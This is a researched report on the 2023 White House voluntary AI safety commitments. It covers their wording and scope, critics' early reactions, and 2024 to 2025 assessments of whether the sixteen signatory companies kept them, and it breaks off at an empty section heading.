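# The 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments and whether companies kept them

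## What did the companies promise the White House?

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. Sixteen companies made them to US President Joe Biden's administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments include testing new models for dangerous abilities, guarding those models against theft and labelling AI-made pictures and sound. The United States had no general law on AI at the time, and the administration presented the commitments as a first step towards one.

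In May 2023, two months before the first signing, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe products. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) mentions that meeting, a follow-up on cybersecurity that the companies asked for, and consultations with twenty other governments. According to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), the White House hoped to get ahead of what some key officials saw as a reckless first rollout of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request).

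The companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (the July signatories) signed on 21 July 2023. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the president called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and added that managing the risks of AI would also take new laws and oversight. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (the September signatories) followed on 12 September 2023. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). That announcement mentions Apple in only one sentence and doesn't specify which of the two versions of the commitments the company signed.

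### The eight commitments

The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is a few pages long. It lists commitments 1 and 2 under safety, 3 and 4 under security, and 5 to 8 under trust. Each commitment has a one-sentence title and a paragraph of detail, which contains most of the leeway companies have in meeting it.

Commitment 1 concerns red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or do harm so that they find its flaws. Companies promise to develop a detailed red-teaming regime, with testers from inside and outside the firm, for all major public releases of new models. They promise "significant attention" to five areas:

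- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- what a model can do when it has access to tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies also promise to research how AI systems reach their decisions and how to make them harder to misuse, and to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures. The text doesn't define a "major" release or set a minimum amount of outside testing. It also describes safety evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry, which was true in 2023 but makes it hard to show that any given company tested too little.

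Under commitment 2, companies "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They commit more firmly to establishing or joining a forum that develops shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" information sharing, but companies don't have to disclose any particular finding, and they engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". Within days of making the commitments, four of the July signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later.

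Commitment 3 covers the protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model. Companies promise to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". This commitment is more specific than most of the others, but the insider programme only has to match the protection a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects those poorly can comply with a weak programme.

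Commitment 4 is the easiest to check. A company must either set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly report weaknesses in its AI systems, or extend an existing bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders who find and report flaws) to cover those systems. The company decides how much to pay and how broadly to define a weakness.

Commitment 5 has the most exceptions. Companies promise to mark AI-generated audio and visual content with provenance data attached to the file, a watermark hidden in it, or both, to show that AI made it. They also promise tools that let people check whether a piece of content came from the company's own system. The marks must identify the model or service but need not identify the user. The promise does not cover AI-written text, content that people can readily tell from reality, or content designed to be recognisable as AI-made, like the default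 voice of an AI assistant. The duty to mark content applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. There is no deadline for developing one, so a company that hasn't done so can keep releasing unmarked images without breaking the commitment.

In commitment 6, companies promised that with every significant new public release they would publish a report, which developers usually call a model card or system card. The report "should include" the safety evaluations the company ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies promised to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decides what is responsible. The exception has a real purpose, since a detailed account of how a model helps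 with a pathogen could itself do harm. But an outsider who finds a gap in a report cannot tell whether the company left something out as a precaution or through neglect.

Commitments 7 and 8 are the loosest. In commitment 7, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Almost any large technology company could point to something it does under each of these. In the title of commitment 8, companies promise to "develop and deploy" advanced AI for society's greatest challenges, but in the paragraph beneath it they promise only to "support" research and development on problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They also promise to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology. Commitment 8 is an odd item in a list of safeguards,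 since a company can meet much of it by doing more of its ordinary business.

None of the eight commitments has a deadline or a measure of success, and the text names no one to monitor the companies and sets no penalty for failure. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) called the lack of a monitor a key design flaw. They also judged the wording so vague in places that it was unclear what a commitment was meant to achieve or what a company had to do to satisfy it. To score the companies, as discussed later, they had to create their own tests.

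The commitments also have no fixed end date. The companies intend to stand by them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Stating an intention is weaker than making a promise, and the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count or what qualifies as "substantially the same issues".

### Which models the commitments cover

Both versions contain a scope clause that limits which models the commitments apply to. The July clause covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every product then on the market. Its examples of that frontier were GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2 (both from OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic), PaLM 2 (Google) and Titan (Amazon). The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models that surpass the signing company's own "current most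 advanced model".

The September clause covers more releases than the July clause for a developer that trails the leaders. Suppose a company's best model is well behind GPT-4, and the company releases a successor that outperforms its old model but not GPT-4. The successor is outside the scope of the July clause, but the September clause commits the company to red-team it and publish a report on it. For a company already at the frontier, the two clauses are nearly equivalent, and both exclude a smaller or cheaper model that is less capable than its flagship.

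The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the date of signing, in which case the July threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 in mid-2023 and more models exceed it as the technology improves. It could also refer to the date of each release, in which case a July signatory's new model is in scope only if it is more powerful than every model already released. The list of named models perhaps favours the first reading, but the text is not explicit. It also does not include a test for "overall more powerful", such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing power used in training.

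The clause also applies only "where commitments mention particular models". Commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 refer to models or systems in scope. Commitments 2, 7 and 8, which include some of the vaguest promises, do not, so they seem to apply regardless of what a company releases.

The September text widened the scope for many companies, but it also added qualifiers. According to its introduction, companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI, and the handling of risks depends on what each system can do. Companies should now give attention to the five red-teaming areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Commitments 1 and 2 include a phrase about consistency with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Some of this is reasonable, given that the September signatories included a chipmaker and a data-labelling firm alongside model developers.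 The mention of contracts is harder to defend, because a company could in principle agree to terms that prevent it from sharing what it finds. Commitments 3 to 8 are the same in both versions.

### The fact sheet and the text

Most people who read about the commitments in July 2023 read the fact sheet or news reports based on it. In several places, the fact sheet's wording is firmer than that of the commitments themselves.

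| Subject | Fact sheet | Text of the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external testing of AI systems "before their release" | A red-teaming regime for major public releases of models in scope, with no explicit timing |
| Model weights | Release "only when intended and when security risks are considered" | Protection of unreleased weights, with no rule on when to release them |
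| Labelling | Users "know when content is AI generated" | Audio and visual content only, with exceptions |
| Information sharing | A commitment to share across industry and with governments, civil society and academia | "Work toward" sharing, through a forum that "can facilitate" it |
| Public reporting | Reports on the companies' AI systems, without limits | Reports on significant new releases in scope, with an exception for sensitive results |

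The gap between the fact sheet and the text is narrower on testing than it looks, because commitment 6 refers to adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which makes little sense unless the tests come first. Even so, the text commits companies to less than the fact sheet does. The gap on publication is wider, because both Biden's speech and the introduction to the July text described companies publishing the results of their risk assessments, with no exception for results too sensitive to disclose. The White House issued a second fact sheet in September with nearly the same wording, so the mismatch applies to both groups of signatories. Judging a company by the fact sheets will therefore turn up more broken promises than judging it by the text.

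### First reactions

Commentators noticed the commitments' narrow scope at once. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), staff of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the fact sheet line by line. CNAS fellow Tim Fist pointed out that the commitments would not apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4, and probably not to specialised systems either. Kahn (2023) wrote in *Fortune*, in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, that the pledges therefore did nothing to stop people from using existing models to write malware or misinformation.

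A second group of complaints was about how companies decide to release models. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien observed that the companies had promised to red-team their models without explaining what they would do with the results. The companies had not specified whether senior managers must see the results before approving a launch, or whether outside experts would test the finished model or only an earlier version that the company later changed. Ee and O'Brien also found no account of how a company should decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download and modify.

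That omission mattered most for Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama 2 model the same week. Paul Scharre, director of studies at CNAS, called the fact sheet's line on releasing weights "a gaping hole", because people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. An uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant had appeared online within a day. When Kahn asked Meta how its policy fitted the pledge, a spokesperson defended open release as a way to spread the benefits of AI and let a wide community find and fix flaws. Kahn expected Meta to argue in future that it had "considered" the security risks, which the pledge's wording would allow.

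The administration had not described any way to hold the companies to account, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). EPIC wanted enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators. James Steyer, head of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, said that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges (O'Brien and Miller, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, Associated Press, 2023). Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but he did not name one and conceded that legislation was also necessary (*The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, Michigan Public, 2023).

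Some reviewers doubted that the companies had promised much that was new. Kahn thought they were mostly already publishing their systems' capabilities and limitations. Seamans, a management professor at New York University, was certain in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House* that all seven already tested their products before release. Seamans thought the use of outside testers was new, but the important questions were still open: who the testers would be, whether the government would certify them, and what criteria they would use to call a product safe. This matters for any later verdict, because a company can keep a promise to do what it was already doing without changing its practices.

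There were still serious arguments for the commitments. Fist argued that they had wide coverage because the seven July signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build a frontier model. Another argument was that the companies could start at once, while Congress had yet to agree on a bill. OpenAI argued that the commitments would give lawmakers "specific and concrete practices" to work from. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of information sharing might calm fears that competing companies would breach antitrust law by cooperating on safety. Nonnecke (2023) welcomed the commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, while granting that it was easy to call them too weak, too vague and too late, particularly with the European Union close to passing a binding law.

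Most of these defenders saw the commitments as a beginning. Scharre called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met each commitment, especially in security, where a measure that exists on paper may be far too weak in practice. Ee and O'Brien thought the commitments could become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

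## What did journalists and watchdogs find?

A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review graded the seven July signatories on all eight commitments. For its article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, Heikkilä (2024) asked the companies what they had done to keep each promise. Six answered and Inflection declined. The outside experts who commented included Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University; Merve Hickok, who lectures on AI and democracy at the University of Michigan; and Brandie Nonnecke, who had welcomed the commitments in 2023.

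The companies gave similar accounts to others over the following months. The same six sent updates to the regulatory news service MLex, which Miller (2024) summarised in November in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* In December the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for written statements and later published the replies (Brennan Center, 2025). Six of them, from Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI, covered the White House commitments. The table sets Heikkilä's verdicts beside one example per commitment of the evidence companies offered in these later accounts.

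| Commitment | Verdict, July 2024 | An example from the later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Good | An OpenAI team tests models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse |
| 2. Information sharing | More work needed | Amazon helped host a workshop on AI and biological risk |
| 3. Security of model weights | Good | Google applies its Secure AI Framework throughout development |
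| 4. Outside reports of flaws | More work needed | OpenAI pays $200 to $20,000 for reported vulnerabilities |
| 5. Labelling of AI content | Good | Amazon watermarks every image from its Titan generator |
| 6. Public reporting | More work needed | OpenAI published system cards for GPT-4o, o1 and Sora |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Very good | Google published studies of how people misuse generative AI |
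| 8. Society's challenges | Very good | Microsoft maps populations vulnerable to climate change |

The three lowest grades went to the commitments to share information about risks with outsiders, reward them for finding flaws, and give them reports on the models. The two highest went to commitments 7 and 8, the loosest of the eight. A "very good" on commitment 8 is therefore weaker evidence that companies kept their promise than a "good" on commitment 5, which requires a company to build something it might not otherwise have built.

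Another weakness of all eight grades is that Heikkilä based them on what the companies chose to tell her. A company that tests its models badly can describe its red-teaming in much the same words as one that tests them well.

### Testing before release

All six companies told Miller that internal and external testers had examined their latest systems before release. Anthropic and OpenAI offered the strongest evidence, because they said they let the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies, test new models before launch. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute.

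In the AI newsletter Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024), the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves. Self-replication is one of the five areas listed in commitment 1. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that evaluates AI developers' safety practices. He explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that the project had no funding and no staff besides himself. An outsider can see only the tests that a company discloses.

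A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not specifically test for self-replication, but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. It is arguable whether this amounts to the "significant attention" that companies promised. A model that can't break into a computer unaided is probably less able to copy itself onto one, but the commitment refers to self-replication separately from cyber capabilities, so its drafters seem to have wanted companies to examine both. Meta might also have argued that the commitment did not cover its models because they were no more powerful than the industry frontier, but it did not do so in its reported reply.

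The most detailed dispute over testing concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously, said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

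The tests belonged to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a protocol that the company had published in December 2023 for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to deploy. GPT-4o was its first big trial. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post the company's side in some detail:

- In April the team warned senior executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
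- The team held dry runs in the weeks before launch and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- It told the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, to expect limited time for its analysis.

The same employee said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allocate more time in future.

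The two sides agreed that the preparedness tests took a single week but disagreed on whether that was enough. Some critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, but objected that a launch date fixed in advance left little room for a bad result, although the fallback version would have given OpenAI an alternative. OpenAI also told the Brennan Center that more than 70 external experts had helped assess the model's risks, so the preparedness tests weren't the only scrutiny it received. Commitment 1 sets no minimum testing period, so it is hard to call a rushed week a breach, though it is easier to call it a departure from the "rigorous" testing the public thought it had been promised.

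OpenAI had given an assurance about more time, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources it devoted to safety testing, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*.

Two smaller signatories reported even more limited red-teaming. Stability AI told the Brennan Center that it set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after it signed. Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, told Miller in November 2024 that the company was continuing to work on "internal and external red-teaming". Two months later, Inflection told the Brennan Center that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the external work had hardly begun.

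### Bug bounties and model cards

Commitment 4 was supposed to let outsiders find problems that the companies' own testers missed. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with the models themselves. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's bounties excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and cases in which a model helps someone do harm. A researcher could expect payment for reporting a password leak on a company's website, but might not be paid for showing that the company's chatbot would explain how to make a weapon.

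Even so, Stein-Perlman thought that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". The White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of the weaknesses that a new bounty should cover. But a company may extend an existing bounty instead, and many of those cover only conventional security flaws, so it can satisfy the wording without paying for reports of failures peculiar to AI. Stein-Perlman's overall judgement was that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often with weak measures. That is compatible with Heikkilä's "more work needed" on commitment 4, and explains how a signatory could truthfully claim to have kept its word.

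Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, said at an event in September 2024 that publishing a model card with each major new system, as commitment 6 requires, was something companies had "committed to and have lived up to", Miller reported. OpenAI's list of system cards dates the GPT-4o card to August 2024, three months after the model launched in May. OpenAI published the card for its image generator DALL-E 3 before release, but launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 ahead of the safety report, according to Georgetown Law. Commitment 6 has no deadline, so a late report may still count as a kept promise, but it is of little use to anyone deciding at launch whether to rely on the model.

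Buchanan's claim fits the smaller companies less well. In January 2025, eighteen months after signing, Inflection wrote that "beyond our Terms of Service" it planned to publish regular reports on its systems' abilities and limits. Palantir answered the same question by citing its published ethics principles, which describe the company's approach rather than any particular model.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, the privacy group that had asked for enforceable rules in 2023, told Transformer that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results". He thought they had assembled the "trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. EPIC also filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission.

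### Information sharing, security and labelling

Google's reply to the Brennan Center shows why commitment 2 is difficult to grade. Under information sharing, the company listed its contributions to a federal research computing pilot, an industry safety benchmark, guidance from the non-profit Partnership on AI, and a contest to find harmful images, as well as a further set of voluntary pledges it signed in Seoul. These are all forms of cooperation, but none shows Google telling a government or a competitor about a particular dangerous capability or an attempt to defeat its safeguards, the subjects the commitment names.

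OpenAI came closer. It said it had given the American and British safety institutes early access to a research version of its o1 model. It also said that, after signing the commitments, it had started a Frontier Model Forum working group on a confidential channel for developers to warn one another of significant risks. The company described the channel as the group's goal, so it is unclear whether anyone had used it.

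Outsiders have the least evidence about commitment 3. Inflection said it encrypts its model weights and runs additional background checks on staff who handle them, and OpenAI said it restricts access to those who need it. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, but this means Heikkilä's verdict of "good" depends almost wholly on trusting what they say. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, had made the general point to the Post in July: "We have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

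Labelling produced more visible results. Microsoft told Miller that since late 2023 it had automatically attached provenance data to images made with DALL-E 3. OpenAI said it did the same for all DALL-E 3 images and for videos from Sora, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Google extended its SynthID watermark from images and audio to video and text, although commitment 5 doesn't cover text.

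The companies were fairly open about the limits of these tools. OpenAI acknowledged that people can remove C2PA data from a file, and Google called its own methods "nascent and case-specific". Inflection admitted that it did not yet have a formal watermarking system, but this isn't clearly a breach because commitment 5 set no deadline.

### What a company's own account is worth

Most of this evidence came from the companies themselves, and the Brennan Center's work shows the limits of such evidence. The center's December 2024 request covered both the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord, a pledge on deceptive election content that 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024. Its later analysis, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rated only the Munich accord. The ratings therefore do not assess the White House commitments, although the two pledges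 are sometimes easy to confuse because several companies signed both and each has eight points.

The elections accord is still a useful comparison because it also relied on voluntary reporting and had no independent monitor. Across three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of their eight promises, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's own request. According to the Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), reviewers accepted each company's claims as true and did no outside checking. They also marked a promise as not met when a company said nothing about it, and 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report. The scores can therefore be too high for a company that describes its work well and too low for one that does the work but doesn't report it.

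The Center's search for company statements is more informative about the White House commitments than its ratings are. Before writing to the companies, the Center looked for statements on their progress and found none from Inflection, Palantir or Stability AI. More than a year after signing, these three had apparently given the public little to judge them by before the Center contacted them.

In an AI Lab Watch post on tracking such promises, Stein-Perlman had proposed that developers announce the good things they do and, where relevant, demonstrate that they are doing them. The companies announced a lot in their 2024 updates, but Miller noticed that none of the updates sent to MLex contained the word "audit". Bommasani later joined Wang and colleagues in scoring the companies on their public disclosures, as the next section describes.

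### Did the commitments cause any of it?

Bommasani also objected to the 2024 assessment because he doubted that the commitments had caused the measures the companies listed, which they might have taken anyway. Better reporting would not answer this objection.

Some companies' replies to the Brennan Center pointed to work that predated the commitments. Palantir, asked about commitment 4, cited a bug bounty it had started in 2019 and expanded in 2020. OpenAI, asked about commitment 7, cited a grant programme on democratic input to AI that it had announced in May 2023, two months before it signed. Google introduced its whole answer as "building on work that we started back in 2014". Much of what Palantir promised required little of it because, as the company observed, most of the commitments were written for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on),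 and developing these was not its main business.

Other measures followed the signing, including OpenAI's working group on warnings between developers and the $10 million AI Safety Fund. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists set up the fund in October 2023, and it paid out over $3 million to twelve grantees in its first round. Timing alone doesn't show that the commitments caused these measures, because public alarm about AI, customers' demands and the prospect of European regulation also gave companies reasons to act. The commitments may have affected governments more than the companies. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president for public policy, called them a foundation for the industry's work with policymakers.

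Former insiders doubted that the good practices would last. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said she had learned there "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI in February, said companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. In written testimony, David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta's responsible AI team, used Facebook to show why competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep (Harris, 2024). Facebook had chosen to cut back on viral videos in 2018 and lost that audience to TikTok. He said Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win it back with the same kind of video. He called the White House commitments "positive steps" but insufficient.

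Hickok similarly saw "some good practices towards their own products" but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance or protecting rights at large, according to a comment republished by the University of Michigan School of Information. People inside the industry also supported going beyond voluntary promises. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that there would eventually have to be "external assessments with teeth". Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei told a meeting of safety experts in San Francisco in late 2024 that mandatory testing of powerful systems would be necessary within about a year.

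## How did the companies score when the promises became a checklist?

The 2024 assessments relied mostly on what companies chose to tell a reporter or a research institute. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities published a far more detailed study, which scored all sixteen signatories on public documents. Several of its percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on choices that the wording of the commitments doesn't settle.

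### How the scoring worked

Because the commitments set no measure of success, the researchers split the text into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question taken from a phrase in the commitments. Commitment 7, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Commitment 4 has two indicators and commitment 6 has seven. Scoring sixteen companies on all 30 indicators required 480 judgments.

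The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and usage policies. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to score companies on something the companies control. They searched manually, then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator and read the documents it linked to. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that arguably falls outside the July scope clause.

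Two of the four authors independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments (75.6%), and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous because ones and zeros are almost equally common in the final scores, so two people scoring at random in the same proportions would agree about half the time. A rough correction for chance gives about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments.

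A score of one means that the researchers found enough public documentation to satisfy the indicator. A zero means that they found nothing relevant or that what they found was insufficient, not that the company broke its promise. The researchers acknowledge that companies had not promised to publish most of this information outside commitment 6, although commitment 1 does include publishing red-teaming procedures. Inflection, for example, scored zero on all three indicators for the security of model weights, but within weeks of the cut-off date it described some protections for them to the Brennan Center.

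### One indicator from promise to score

In commitment 1, companies promised "significant attention" to five areas of risk, including tool use and self-replication. Wang and colleagues turned this into an indicator called "red teaming coverage of risks". To earn the point, a company had to show that its red-teaming covered all five.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for red-teaming, which required evidence of testing in all five risk areas. Companies with partial evidence got zero, the same as those with none. OpenAI's evidence was its system card for o1, which describes external testing in all five areas. Google got zero because its technical report on Gemini described red-teaming for weapons and societal risks, among others, but not for the effects of tool use. Microsoft got zero because PyRIT, its red-teaming toolkit, did not cover self-replication. The researchers found no sign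 that Meta had tested for self-replication or tool use, and they found nothing relevant for Cohere or Stability AI.

The scores alone can't show whether a company failed to do the work or only failed to publish it. Meta's zero on self-replication testing probably reflects a real gap, since a spokesperson had told Transformer that the company did not specifically test for it. Inflection's zeros on weight security may reflect only a failure to publish.

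### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%. Apple was last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, and every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it.

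The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories about 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain the difference, and suggest that the commitments suited the earlier group's business better. Inflection's result supports their view, since it signed in July and still scored below the September average. The scores divide more clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while none of the other ten companies scored above 53%. Forum membership itself earned a company two points for information sharing, but that added less than 7 percentage points to its score, a small part of the gap.

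The companies scored highest on labelling AI content, with an average of 92%. They averaged 64% on public reporting, 55% on research into societal risks and about 50% on information sharing. Red-teaming and help with society's challenges both averaged 35%, and outside reports of flaws averaged 34%. The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where none earned all three points. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

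The authors accept that a company can weaken its security by describing it in too much detail. But public documents showed that at least one company had met each of the three weight-security indicators, so they argue that the others could disclose more without giving much away. This is a fair answer to companies that publish nothing about weight security, though it doesn't show that those companies protect their weights poorly.

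All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The criterion was much stricter than the promise to "help" citizens, and required a sustained programme covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no credit because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities.

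The researchers scored child protection more leniently. Meta earned the point by working with two organisations that combat child sexual abuse, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They also questioned whether promises as broad as those in commitment 7 mean much.

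### Problems in the numbers

The abstract's 17% average for weight security depends on how Palantir is scored. Sixteen companies scored on three indicators could earn 48 points in total. The 17% figure represents 8 points, with none for Palantir. In the appendix, however, Wang and colleagues give Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. That makes 11 of 48, or 23%, the figure in the results section of the published paper. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 of 45, or 18%. This recalculated figure is probably the fairest, since a company with no frontier model to protect has neither kept nor broken the promise. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment in all three calculations.

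The overall average also varies. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives it as 52% on the proceedings website, 53% in the preprint and 54% in the published paper. The paper's results section gives 53.3%, but the company scores listed beside it average only 52.5%. Palantir's three default points account for most of the difference. The preprint's main text also gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same 83% score as OpenAI, although its scores for the individual commitments add up to 80% for Anthropic and 73% for Microsoft. These errors are small, but at the top of the ranking only a single point separates OpenAI from Anthropic, Anthropic from Google, and Google from Microsoft.

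The companies' ranking also depends on how the commitments are weighted. Each indicator counts equally, so commitment 6 makes up almost a quarter of a company's total and commitment 4 only a fifteenth. The preprint also contains averages that weight the eight commitments equally. With that weighting, the overall average falls to 48% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

The average for labelling is too high because half the companies had flagship models that produced no sound or images, and the researchers gave each of them all four points by default. The eight companies to which the promise applied still averaged about 84%, so labelling's high ranking is real, but the default points distort the companies' totals. Without the four labelling indicators, Anthropic's score falls from 24 of 30 to 20 of 26, or 77%, level with Google, and Inflection's falls from 37% to 27%. Stability AI, which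 makes image models and had to earn its labelling points, stays at 37%.

The scoring of commitment 4 is too harsh. A company could keep the promise by either creating a new bounty or extending an old one, but the researchers made these alternatives into two indicators, so a company that did only one scored 50%. Google lost a point for extending its existing bounty instead of creating a new one, and Inflection lost a point because it had no existing bounty to extend. If either action were enough, the average would rise from 34% to 50%, and all six Forum members would score 100%. Even then, a full score wouldn't show that a company's bounty covered the most important failures. The researchers credited OpenAI with extending its bounty to "model issues", although Stein-Perlman had found that the bounty excluded them.

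The researchers also applied their criteria more strictly to some companies than to others. They denied Cohere and Inflection the point for limiting access to model weights because Cohere had described limits on access to cloud infrastructure and Inflection had described limits on access to data and code. Google got the point for limiting access to staff with a business need, although the stated justification doesn't mention weights either. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite model but got no credit because it hadn't explained how the testing worked. Cohere got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public contest, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

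The scores are also hard to interpret when a company may have good reason to withhold results. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety evaluations but lost the point for them because they included no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Commitment 6 has an exception for sensitive results, so these companies may not have run the tests, or they may have run them and used the exception.

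Companies earned some points for work that came before the promises. Meta earned two points under commitment 8, for a climate project and an education programme, based on documents from 2022. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children based on a page from 2019. A high score therefore doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour. Bommasani raised the same objection to the magazine's assessment in 2024.

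### Comparison with the magazine's verdicts

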